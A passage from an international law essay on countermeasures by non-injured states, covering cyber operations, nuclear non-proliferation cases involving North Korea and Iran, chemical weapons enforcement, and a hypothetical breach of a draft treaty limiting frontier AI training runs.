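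Supporters of proxy countermeasures argue that if H may use force at V's request in collective self-defence, it should be able to do something milder. Jackson and Paddeu reply that every state has a legal interest in the ban on force, so H does not depend on V's request alone. The UN Charter also expressly provides for collective self-defence, and no treaty of comparable reach does the same for countermeasures. V's ability to hire a private company to hack R does not justify H doing the same, because H, unlike the company, has a duty under international law to respect R's sovereignty, and V cannot release H from it. Similarly, in contract law, a customer cheated by a supplier cannot authorise another customer to stop paying its own bills to that supplier.

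Past practice offers little support for proxy countermeasures. In 1980 the nine members of the European Community agreed on sanctions against Iran for holding American embassy staff hostage. It is unclear whether those sanctions breached any obligation, and the hostage-taking probably breached an obligation owed to all states. In the 1950s France and the United States conditionally agreed that Britain could take Albanian gold the three countries held, because Albania had not paid the damages it owed Britain in the *Corfu Channel* case. But Britain wanted to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice, and it argued that all states had an interest in compliance with such judgments. James Crawford was more sympathetic to proxy countermeasures. According to Delerue, Crawford argued that the Court might have decided *Nicaragua v. United States* differently if the injured states had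 asked for American help.

Kaljulaid proposed proxy countermeasures, and the table shows much less support for these than for general-interest countermeasures. Costa Rica clearly accepts them, Estonia has done so since 2021, and Ireland probably does. Most other supporters of countermeasures by non-injured states rely on the importance of the obligation breached, which would seldom help the victim of an ordinary cyberattack.

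In the third form, V takes the countermeasure itself and H only helps, for instance by supplying software or information about R's network. Under Article 16 of the 2001 Articles, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another to commit a wrongful act that would also be wrongful for the helper. If V's countermeasure is lawful, H has not helped with a wrongful act. Dias concludes that such help is lawful provided it breaches no other rule. Canada rejects collective cyber countermeasures but also accepts assistance at the victim's request, as long as decisions about the response "remain solely with the injured State".

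Jackson and Paddeu find this view plausible but hesitate to adopt it. They argue that the law merely tolerates countermeasures, and that the permission is personal to the injured state. In their example from criminal law theory, a mother diverts a runaway train away from her daughter and kills two other children. The law might permit her to do this without permitting a stranger to help her. The comparison is not very persuasive, because the two children have done nothing wrong, while the target of a lawful countermeasure has broken the law.

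Assistance still has limits. H may not give V secrets that a treaty with R requires it to keep, because H would itself be breaching the treaty. If V's countermeasure is disproportionate, H may be responsible for helping. Jackson and Paddeu suggest that an operation is attributable to both states if each makes an essential and concerted contribution, and H would then need its own legal ground for it. It will be hard to tell whether H has only assisted if it writes the code and finds the way into R's network while V only gives the order. H could lend V a cyber unit, whose acts would be attributable to V alone if V had exclusive control of it. But governments seldom give up all control of their military units, and R might not accept that H had no part in the unit's acts.

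A small state can therefore already get much of the technical help that Estonia wanted. It cannot rely on an ally's economic power in the same way, because if H suspended its trade agreement with R, that would be H's own act, which H would have to justify.

States and scholars disagree about whether the law should go further. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) contrast the objections of technologically advanced states such as France and Canada with the view of past victims that collective countermeasures are needed to protect vulnerable states. Jackson and Paddeu doubt that allowing collective countermeasures would do much to correct inequality, since powerful states would still choose which victims to help and could use that help as a pretext for attacking rivals. Even Hathaway, Mills and Poston, who support third-party countermeasures after breaches of obligations *erga omnes*, write in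 their Lieber Institute article that the risk of "international vigilantism" is too great to allow them after every cyberattack.

### Demands, notice and attribution

The notice that Article 52 requires is a problem in cyberspace because an operation against R's servers may depend on a weakness in its network. If V announces the operation, R can repair the weakness and also learns what V can do. Giving notice also takes time, and a cyber operation can spread across several countries in seconds.

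Austria considers the exception that waives notice for urgent measures particularly relevant to cyber countermeasures. Canada wrote, in the text published by the CCDCOE, that states still need to define the scope of notification through practice. Dias argues that the existing rules are flexible enough for covert, rapid and direct responses. This argument is convincing about notice. The exception does not waive the requirement to first demand that the responsible state stop, but the injured state can usually make that demand without revealing how it will respond.

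Complete secrecy is harder to reconcile with the purpose of countermeasures, because R cannot give in to pressure without knowing who is applying it and why. A secret operation may still stop an attack by disabling the computers that R is using, but it does not persuade R to change its conduct.

Uncertain attribution is the more serious difficulty, because V has to know which state to address. Attackers often route their operations through computers in other countries, and investigators who identify them must still establish whether they acted for a state. The known attackers in Costa Rica's case were criminals. Costa Rica could have taken countermeasures against Russia only if Russia was responsible for their conduct or had breached a duty of its own to prevent it. If Costa Rica had been mistaken about this, its own measures would have been wrongful. V might also breach an obligation to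 a neutral country by disabling a server there.

H faces the same difficulties and has less direct knowledge. It may have to rely on V's evidence, or it may have better intelligence that it cannot publish. One proposed safeguard against abuse is to allow third-party countermeasures only after a widely acknowledged breach, as the Institut de droit international suggested in 2005. This condition works for an invasion, which other governments can see for themselves, but it works much less well for a cyber operation whose origin only a few intelligence agencies can trace.

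Secrecy also slows the development of customary law, because governments cannot accept or protest against an operation they do not know about. Delerue found that no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, although some may have carried one out without saying so. The cyber papers therefore contain statements of legal belief that almost no cyber practice supports. States have a great deal of practice with sanctions but have made few such statements about them.

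### Can practice prove a legal belief?

Eight governments fall far short of a general practice accepted as law. Supporters of a customary right also have to count states that imposed sanctions without giving a legal view. Christian Tams assumes that states act on a legal conviction unless something indicates otherwise, so one can usually infer *opinio juris* from their conduct. Martin Dawidowicz accepts the inference here because the rule would permit conduct rather than require it, the practice is regular, and he sees no sign that the acting states thought it unlawful. He adds that a government that decides to respond for political reasons can still have made a legal judgment about the breach.

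The International Court of Justice has sometimes reasoned in this way. In *Nicaragua v. Colombia*, a dispute over the seabed, it treated state practice as indicating *opinio juris* even though the states may also have had other motives. But the Court found that the practice in that case was widespread and uniform over a long period.

Hofer replies that sanctions are too ambiguous for such an inference. A government that stops trade may regard the measure as retorsion, rely on a treaty exception, or accept the risk of breaking the law. In its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, the International Law Commission required separate proof of practice and belief, and Hofer argues that deriving one from the other counts the same evidence twice. In her view, *opinio juris* also lets states prevent their own conduct from becoming a rule that others could use. On her account, the American and British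 objections of 2000 may have been a deliberate refusal to let their practice become law.

She points out that sanctioning governments have used other arguments in court. When Iran sued over American sanctions, the United States relied on a security exception in the two countries' 1955 treaty. The European Court of Justice upheld measures against the Russian oil company Rosneft under a security clause in the EU's agreement with Russia. These cases show that sanctions often have another legal explanation. They don't prove that the governments rejected third-party countermeasures, since a lawyer who can use a treaty exception will naturally do so first.

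Governments do use the word "countermeasures" when they consider themselves injured, which further weakens the inference that Tams and Dawidowicz draw. In June 2023 the United States announced "countermeasures" against Russia's violations of New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, expressly provides for countermeasures against states that put economic pressure on the EU or its members. A general reluctance to name the legal basis for coercive measures therefore cannot fully explain why the same governments avoid the word when they act on behalf of other states. They may well doubt that they have the right to do so, as the British Foreign Office did in 1998.

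Hofer's argument is strongest for embargoes and asset freezes, which a government may honestly believe breach no obligation. Hathaway, Mills and Poston write that Western asset freezes "must implicitly rely" on the law of countermeasures, but they assume that the freezes breach an obligation. Hofer's argument is weaker where a government suspends a treaty that does not allow suspension, because the breach is fairly clear and only the government's view of its excuse is uncertain. She also applies her test unevenly, since she finds possible legal doubt in the reluctance to confiscate Russia's reserves, although that reluctance is equally ambiguous.

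Her standard may also be too strict. Jackson and Paddeu quote the scholar Fernando Lusa Bordin's remark that few customary rules "can survive the brutal scrutiny of the magnifying glass", and they recommend applying the two requirements flexibly. But they too find the law uncertain, so the disagreement about method probably affects the result less than it seems.

Austria, Estonia, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland all took part in the EU's measures against Russia, and all six have accepted some right of third-party countermeasures. Poland gave aggression as its example ten months after the invasion of Ukraine. For these states there is both practice and a stated legal belief, so the belief no longer has to be inferred from the practice. However, their general statements do not establish that they regarded any particular measure as a countermeasure.

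Six EU members cannot create a general custom, but their positions make it hard to maintain that *opinio juris* is missing altogether. Hofer concludes that custom does not yet permit third-party countermeasures but acknowledges that a gradual shift may be under way. In 2024, Dias similarly found insufficient evidence of a right to act in the general interest, but growing support for one since the invasion. A government could provide much better evidence by pleading countermeasures as the legal ground for a specific act. Poland and the Netherlands could do so in response to Russia's complaint over the airspace closures, if the case reaches the merits.

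## Nuclear non-proliferation: North Korea and Iran

States may not need a right of third-party countermeasures to respond to a serious breach of an arms control treaty. Under Article 42(b)(ii) of the 2001 Articles, a breach that radically changes the position of all the other parties injures each of them, so each may take ordinary countermeasures.

Suppose ten neighbouring states agree to destroy their long-range missiles, and one secretly keeps two hundred. The other nine may have suffered no damage, and the missiles may not threaten any one of them in particular. But each gave up its own missiles because the others promised to do the same, and each must now ask whether it is safe to stay disarmed. Under a human rights treaty, by contrast, if one party tortures prisoners, the others can go on treating their own prisoners decently at no extra risk.

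The most important test of this argument is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and includes almost every state. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. These five promise in Article I not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. The remaining parties promise in Article II not to manufacture or acquire them, and accept safeguards in Article III, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

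### Which breaches injure every party

Asada notes that some scholars think the International Law Commission's commentary is wrong to list nuclear-free-zone treaties under both Article 42 and Article 48, because they believe the two articles cover different kinds of obligation. He thinks an obligation can belong to both. An interdependent obligation always protects a common interest of the parties, so it is a special kind of obligation *erga omnes partes*, and the seriousness of the breach decides which article applies. For example, a party to a nuclear-free zone injures all the others if it builds a bomb, but they are only non-injured states if it submits a report late.

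Asada uses this distinction to assess sanctions that the Security Council has neither ordered nor recommended. If such a sanction breaks an obligation and the target has not consented to it, he sees countermeasures as the only general excuse. The clearest case in which a large number of states may take them is a significant breach of an interdependent obligation. He finds the law uncertain for a smaller breach and for a genocide that injures no other state. A party to a disarmament treaty may therefore have a firmer right to respond to a significant breach of the treaty, such as hiding missiles, than to such a genocide.

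There is disagreement over how serious the breach must be. In a passage from 2000 that Asada quotes, James Crawford wrote that "any breach" of such an obligation undermines every other party's position enough to injure it. In its final commentary, the Commission took the narrower view that not every breach would have this effect. The narrower view is more sensible. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium and separated a similar amount of plutonium without telling the IAEA. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council. The experiments probably breached South Korea's safeguards obligations, but they gave Japan or Brazil little reason to reconsider their promises not to build nuclear weapons.

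Singh (2014), in *Countermeasures and the Iranian Nuclear Issue*, distinguishes safeguards duties closely connected with the ban on weapons, such as disclosing a facility's existence, from those that are not, such as meeting a reporting deadline. He thinks technical non-compliance with even the first kind is too minor to entitle every party to take countermeasures.

Singh also doubts that an Iranian bomb would injure every party to the NPT. Article 42(b)(ii) concerns a breach's effect on the other states' further performance of "the obligation", which Singh takes to mean the same obligation that the wrongdoer broke. Article II binds only states without nuclear weapons. The United States never promised not to manufacture them, so an Iranian bomb could not change its position with respect to that obligation. It might make the United States reconsider its promise in Article I not to help others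 make them, but that is a different obligation. Singh argues that safeguards duties are not interdependent on this strict test.

Singh's reading follows the text closely but has an odd result. The breach must change the position of all the other states to which the wrongdoer owed the obligation. On this reading, an Iranian bomb would not injure Japan, which has promised not to build one, because it would not change the position of the United States, which has made no such promise. The NPT would therefore fail the test, while a regional treaty under which every party made the same promise would pass. The Commission probably did not intend this when it chose disarmament as its main example. But it wrote "the obligation", and a government that relied on a broader reading to impose sanctions would be taking a real legal risk.

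Urs (2024), in *The elusiveness of 'interdependent obligations'*, doubts that the category is easy to define. The disagreement between Asada and Singh supports this doubt, since they start from the same provision and reach different conclusions about the world's main nuclear treaty. Courts have not settled the matter. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued Britain in 2014 for failing to pursue nuclear disarmament. Asada notes that the Marshall Islands claimed to be both an injured and a non-injured state. The International Court of Justice did not have to decide which status applied, because it dismissed the case on the ground that no dispute had existed between the two countries.

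### Suspending the same treaty

The Commission borrowed the idea of interdependent obligations from its earlier work on treaties. Gerald Fitzmaurice, its rapporteur on that subject, used the term in a 1957 report. His idea became Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets any party other than the violator suspend a treaty with interdependent obligations after a material breach. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose.

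| | Suspension under Article 60(2)(c) | Countermeasures under Article 42(b)(ii) |
|---|---|---|
| What must be interdependent | The treaty | The obligation breached |
| Required effect of the breach | Radically changes every party's position as to its obligations under the treaty | Radically changes all the other states' position as to that obligation |
| What a state may stop performing | The same treaty, in whole or in part | Any obligation it owes the violator, within the limits of Article 50 |
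| Who is affected legally | Every party to the treaty | Only the violator |

Singh accepts that an Iranian bomb would meet the Vienna Convention's test, which refers to the treaty as a whole, because the bomb would threaten the whole structure of the NPT, including the promises of the nuclear-weapon states. He objects to applying this broad test in the law of responsibility, where the text is narrower.

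The right to suspend is therefore easier to establish, but it is of little use against a violator. If Iran built a bomb, Japan could suspend its own promise not to build one. This would put no economic pressure on Iran and would alarm South Korea and other neighbours that had kept their promises to Japan. They could then cite the same breach to suspend their own obligations. A state may need suspension to avoid having to stay disarmed while a rival arms, but if several states use it, the treaty collapses. A small state with no nuclear programme gains nothing from being free to start one.

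Countermeasures do not allow Japan to build a nuclear weapon in response to another state's breach. They excuse a breach only towards the wrongdoer, and building a weapon would also breach Japan's obligation to 190 other states. A state taking countermeasures has to withhold something it can deny to the violator alone, such as trade, landing rights or information.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limits tanks, artillery and aircraft. Russia stopped implementing it in 2007. In November 2011 the United States and its NATO allies stopped giving Russia the data that the treaty required, but they continued to send it to the other parties and kept to the limits on weapons. This put some pressure on Russia without starting the arms race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

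### North Korea's withdrawal

A state accused of breaking a treaty may also leave it. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. The IAEA later found discrepancies in its declarations and asked for a special inspection, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its notice one day before it took effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced its immediate withdrawal, arguing that it only had to wait out the last day of the 1993 notice.

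Many governments have not accepted that North Korea validly withdrew from the NPT. They doubt that a state can revive a ten-year-old notice of withdrawal, or that a state already in breach can escape its obligations by leaving. But the NPT has no body that can decide the question, and the parties have avoided it at successive conferences. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council ordered sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal. The Council could do so without deciding whether North Korea was still bound by the NPT, because it may act against a threat to the peace even if nobody has broken the law.

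States that take countermeasures on their own have to decide whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT when it tested a nuclear weapon. If it was, the test revealed a grave breach of Article II, and the other parties could argue that they were all injured. If it had left, the NPT no longer prohibited the weapon, and a countermeasure against a lawful act is itself unlawful.

A valid withdrawal would not have erased earlier breaches. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty does not affect legal situations that arose while it applied. Other states could still hold North Korea responsible for what it concealed before 2003, and could argue that reparation required it to give up plutonium it had produced in breach of the treaty. They would find it harder to use the NPT to demand that North Korea stop work begun after a valid withdrawal, but since 2006 they have been able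 to rely on the Security Council's resolutions for that.

Governments have seldom had to justify sanctions on North Korea as countermeasures, because they owe it few legal obligations. In October 2006 Japan closed its ports to North Korean ships and banned all imports from the country, which went well beyond what the UN Security Council had ordered. But Japan did not recognise North Korea and had no trade treaty with it, and North Korea did not belong to the WTO. Japan's measures therefore probably broke no obligation to North Korea, which would make them retorsion and lawful whether or not North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid.

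### Iran and the EU's oil embargo

Iran has remained in the NPT and says it has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV. In 2002 the world learned of facilities at Natanz and Arak, and the IAEA later established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for about eighteen years. In September 2005 the agency's governing board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 it reported the case to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, which produces fuel for reactors and, if taken further, for bombs. It then imposed four rounds of sanctions, the last and most extensive in June 2010. In November 2011 the IAEA published evidence of possible weapons work, including a document that would have given Iran part of the knowledge needed to build a warhead.

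It was not clear what Iran had done wrong under the NPT. Singh says it is widely accepted that Iran breached some safeguards obligations, but unclear which ones. Some of them may have come only from Iran's agreement with the IAEA, in which case Iran arguably owed them to the agency and not to other states. Whether Iran had breached Article II depends on what "manufacture" means. If it includes designing a warhead or testing components, the 2011 evidence may show a breach, but if it means only assembling a weapon, Iran had not committed one. Singh cites the American scholar Daniel Joyner for the view that Iran had not breached Article II. Iran said that the IAEA had exceeded its mandate.

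On 23 January 2012 the EU banned imports of Iranian oil and froze the assets of Iran's central bank in Europe, with exceptions for legitimate trade. The EU had been buying roughly a fifth of Iran's oil exports. The Security Council had required neither step. In its 2010 resolution, the Council noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work, and urged vigilance over dealings with Iranian banks, including the central bank. This gave the EU a reason to act but did not authorise it to break an obligation. The Council's list of companies and goods that members had to target did not give them a general licence to add others.

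The EU said it took the measures because of its deepening concern over Iran's nuclear programme and the IAEA's report, and European ministers accused Iran of violating UN and IAEA resolutions. They wanted Iran to return to negotiations and comply, which fits the purpose of a countermeasure. But the EU did not say that Iran had injured EU member states, or claim a right to act on behalf of others.

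The EU may not have needed to justify its ban on Iranian oil as a countermeasure. Iran was not a WTO member, and talks on a trade agreement with the EU had stalled years earlier, so the EU had no general obligation to buy Iranian oil. The EU also gave companies until July 2012 to complete existing contracts. Although the ban cost Iran far more than the loss of air routes cost Yugoslavia in 1998, it was probably retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. The freeze on the central bank's assets is more likely to have needed justification. Whether it did depends on the disputed scope of a central bank's immunity and on whether the freeze breached individual EU members' investment treaties with Iran.

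The United States was in a different position because its 1955 treaty with Iran promised freedom of commerce. It later invoked the treaty's security exception in court and did not argue that Iran's nuclear conduct had injured every party to the NPT. That argument would have been an obvious alternative if the exception failed, but on Singh's reading it is weakest when a nuclear-weapon state makes it.

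Singh concludes that it is difficult to find a legal basis for countermeasures against Iran by NPT parties such as the United States, Japan and certain EU members. He does not rely on Article 54 because he thinks state practice is too undeveloped. His conclusion applies only to sanctions that broke an obligation, so it matters more for the American sanctions than for the European oil embargo.

Singh also assumes that states may take countermeasures on their own after the Council has imposed sanctions, while noting that the French jurist Alain Pellet disagreed in the International Law Commission in 1992. Singh's assumption seems right unless the Council has ordered otherwise. But the Council's choice of measures affects whether a countermeasure is proportionate, and a state that goes much further should be able to explain why the UN sanctions were not enough.

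### The return of UN sanctions in 2025

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which provided for ending the earlier UN sanctions. Any participating state could start the procedure for restoring them, known as snapback, by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then come back into force after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution keeping them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because the United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution and Russia could not block the return of sanctions.

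The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the agreed limits step by step, citing a clause that let a participant stop performing in whole or in part if others failed to perform. The deal was a political commitment and not a treaty, but what followed shows the danger of suspending an arms control agreement in response to a breach. Each side blamed the other, and by June 2025 Iran had, by the IAEA's estimate, about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. That month the agency's board again found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later.

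On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran. A draft Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, as did a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months. The three European governments, the United States and the UN Secretariat consider that the sanctions came back at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China called the snapback void. They argued that the Europeans had not properly used the nuclear deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves, for instance by keeping sanctions past October 2023, when they had agreed to end them. In their view Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, ending the Council's measures permanently.

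The Council had faced a similar argument in 2020, when the United States tried to bring the sanctions back two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other members refused to recognise the attempt. Russia cited a principle from the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia, that a party which disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. The principle applies less easily to the Europeans, who never left the deal and withheld performance only after Iran had exceeded its limits. They also met the resolution's written conditions, which require a notification and thirty days without a contrary resolution. Their position is the stronger one, but the dispute shows that an enforcement clause can fail to settle matters when the parties disagree about who broke the agreement first.

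Whether the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was valid determines which measures need a separate legal justification. If it was valid, states must apply the sanctions, and the UN Charter overrides any conflicting treaty with Iran. If it was not, a state that freezes the assets of an Iranian company on the UN list needs another legal ground for any obligation the freeze breaches. In September 2025 the EU also restored its oil embargo and its freeze on the Iranian central bank's assets. The earlier UN resolutions never required these measures, so even a valid snapback would not justify them.

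A second war, which the United States and Israel began in February 2026, has since complicated the question of who is injured. *Reparations by Another Name* (Naaman, 2026) reports that the United States and Iran signed a fourteen-point memorandum on 17 June that formally ended military operations and gave them sixty days to negotiate a final deal. The memorandum also mentioned a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction, and this plan became the main point of friction. The sixty days passed without a final agreement, but in mid-October Iran still wanted to use the memorandum as the basis for further talks.

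Naaman considers the reconstruction clause to be reparation whatever the parties call it, because a state can owe reparation without admitting wrongdoing. If the American attacks were unlawful, Iran is an injured state in the ordinary sense and may take countermeasures to obtain reparation. The United States can claim to be injured by Iran's nuclear breaches only under the disputed Article 42(b)(ii).

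Naaman asks whether Iran could put pressure on the United States without breaching its obligations to other states. Iran's threat in December 2011 to suspend transit through the Strait of Hormuz shows the difficulty. According to Singh, the law of the sea seems to rule out such a suspension. Even a good claim against the United States would not excuse Iran for stopping tankers from other countries.

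### Chemical weapons and treaties with their own procedures

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the NPT does not specify how its parties may respond to a violation. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all its parties may suspend a violator's rights under the convention if the violator fails to correct a problem in the time allowed. If banned activities could seriously damage the convention's object and purpose, the conference may recommend "collective measures" to the parties. It must bring especially grave cases to the attention of the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The conference can decide by a two-thirds majority when it cannot reach consensus, so no state has a veto.

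The parties have used these powers against Syria. In April 2021, after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office. In November 2023 it recommended collective measures for the first time, mainly tighter controls on chemicals and equipment that Syria could use to make weapons. Most states could adopt such controls without breaching any obligation to Syria.

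Article XII does not clearly permit more than that, because the collective measures must be "in conformity with international law", which is as circular as the phrase "lawful measures" in Article 54 of the 2001 Articles. A party that wanted to suspend an air services agreement with Syria on the conference's recommendation would still have to show that international law allowed it. It could argue that Syria's use of chemical weapons had injured every party, or rely on a right of non-injured states to take countermeasures. The recommendation would help it prove that the breach was serious and widely acknowledged, but would not give it the right to suspend the agreement.

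A procedure like this could also exclude countermeasures. Under Article 55 of the 2001 Articles, the general rules on responsibility do not apply where special rules govern the same matter. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty that forbids its parties to suspend an obligation under any circumstances, and so rules out suspending it as a countermeasure. A compulsory dispute settlement system, such as the WTO's, can have the same effect.

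In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice set a fairly high bar for treaties to exclude the general law of responsibility. Some states argued that the climate treaties, which have their own compliance procedures, had replaced that law. *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* (Jackson and Paddeu 2026) explains that the Court required a "discernible intention" to exclude the general rules and found none in the text, context or purpose of those treaties. A treaty's compliance procedure is therefore not enough to exclude the general rules.

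By that test, neither the NPT nor the Chemical Weapons Convention seems to exclude countermeasures. The IAEA's board can report a violator to the Security Council, cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of nuclear materials, but the agency's statute does not forbid states from taking other measures. *Countermeasures to Ensure Compliance with Nuclear Non-Proliferation Obligations*, a chapter in a book on non-proliferation law, also treats countermeasures as available despite the IAEA's role and possible UN sanctions. The argument for exclusion is stronger under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its parties specifically empowered the conference to recommend collective measures, and a state that acts alone bypasses the majority vote they agreed to require. But the convention does not say that only the conference may respond, so a party probably keeps its ordinary right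 to take countermeasures, though it would find proportionality easier to defend if it had gone to the conference first.

Drafters can avoid this uncertainty by stating which measures the parties may take, against which breaches, and whether they may take any others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models for limiting the computing power used to train AI. A treaty that copied the convention's enforcement clause word for word would require collective measures to conform with international law but leave unresolved the dispute over what international law allows.

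## A party that breaks a treaty limiting frontier AI

No treaty limits frontier AI, and writers who propose one have paid far more attention to detecting violations than to how the other parties could lawfully respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, covers technical feasibility but not legal problems. The fullest published draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It contains fifteen articles and a commentary. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses and concede that governments would not sign such a text today, but the draft is detailed enough to test the law on.

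### Duties, limits and institutions

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce such a system, so the draft also bans steps towards it. Article I requires each party to refrain from those steps itself, and to prohibit and prevent them within its jurisdiction.

The most specific rules concern training, the computation that turns data into a working AI model. Article IV prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It sets a lower limit of 10^23 for post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, because many powerful models are already public and their holders could otherwise keep improving them. Each party promises not to conduct such runs or permit any entity in its jurisdiction to do so. A run of more than 10^22 operations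 must be reported in advance and approved in writing by American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s must be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and coordinates monitoring. It sits under an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council makes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

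Article XI deals with disputes. A party with a concern notifies the party it suspects, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining party may ask the Council for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. If the Council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the measures in Article XII, which extend to military force. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision and gives no court jurisdiction.

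### One training run and three responses

Suppose a company in state R has hidden 2,000 H100s in an undeclared building and is using them for a run of 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit. Officials in R know and do nothing. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations, on optimistic assumptions. At that rate, the run would cross the limit after about six days and finish after about 29. It would use roughly as much computation as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model it released in 2025.

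Three other parties respond. E, which manufactures AI chips, stops selling them to R. F, a financial centre, freezes the reserves that R's central bank keeps there. A suspends its air services agreement with R at once, although the agreement requires a year's notice. None of the three sits on the Executive Council or has suffered any damage.

E probably needs no legal excuse for refusing to sell chips to R. Article VI gives chip sales between parties a presumption of approval, which makes it harder for the technical body to refuse a sale but does not oblige E to make one. E could argue that the treaty forbids the sale, because Article I bars E from permitting activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. Unless trade law or a supply treaty entitles R to the chips, E's refusal is retorsion and is lawful even if the accusation is false.

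F's position depends on whether a central bank's immunity covers a freeze by executive order, which lawyers dispute. A is plainly breaking a treaty, so it has to rely on the law of countermeasures.

The first possibility is that the run injures every party, as a serious breach of an interdependent obligation does. That claim is stronger here than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Singh doubted that an Iranian bomb would injure every party to that treaty, because its ban on making nuclear weapons binds only some of them, whereas the training limit binds the United States, China and A alike. It is less clear that one run "radically" changes everyone's position. R would point out that dozens of models already exceed the limit, and that A, which has no AI industry, has no promise worth reconsidering. The others would reply that R hid 2,000 chips and nobody can now trust its other declarations.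 They could add that, under Article II, any unauthorised development above the limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. Their reply is convincing if R's officials knew of the run, but much less so if they discovered it late and stopped it.

If each party has only an Article 48 interest, E, F and A may all demand that R stop, but the legality of A's suspension depends on whether non-injured states may take countermeasures, which Article 54 leaves open. The abandoned draft of 2000 would not have helped A, because it did not cover this kind of breach. Customary law contains no duty owed to all states not to build superintelligence, so A could not rely on one.

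| Measure | Does it need an excuse? | If every party is injured | If each has only an Article 48 interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| E stops chip sales | No, unless trade law or a supply treaty gives R a right to buy | Lawful | Lawful |
| F freezes reserves | Disputed | Lawful if proportionate | Lawful if immunity does not cover executive freezes, otherwise doubtful |
| A suspends the air agreement | Yes | Lawful if proportionate and if a demand came first | Doubtful |

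### The company's conduct and the state's duty

R may answer that a private company broke the limit. Under the 2001 Articles, the company's conduct does not become R's own just because R ignored it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), one problem an agreement has to solve is how to tell whether a company's violation has government backing.

The draft largely avoids the problem because R promised not to permit such runs. The other parties have to show only that R knew of the run and could have stopped it, not that R directed the company.

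The case is harder if the officials did not know. Article I requires each party to "prevent" dangerous development, which could mean that R is in breach whenever a prohibited run takes place, however hard it tried to prevent it. The International Court of Justice read a similar duty less strictly in the Bosnian genocide case, holding that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide but does not have to succeed. Article V obliges each party to "ensure" that large clusters are in declared facilities, and in 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal interpreted the same word in another treaty as imposing a duty of diligence. On that reading, R would be in breach if it had never looked for hidden chips, but perhaps not if the company had deceived a competent inspectorate. Drafters who want to make a government responsible for every prohibited run on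 its territory should say so expressly.

Article IV also gives an innocent government a way to show good faith, because a party that discovers a run above the limit must halt it and report it to the technical body. Baker and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a host government to notice a violation on its territory sooner than an international verifier would, so a government that reports nothing invites suspicion.

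A state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. R therefore does not breach its duty to prevent training above the limit until about the sixth day, and a countermeasure taken before then on the basis of a forecast would be premature. But R has been breaking the rules on reporting and declared facilities from the start, and the others can act on those breaches.

### Proof from secret intelligence

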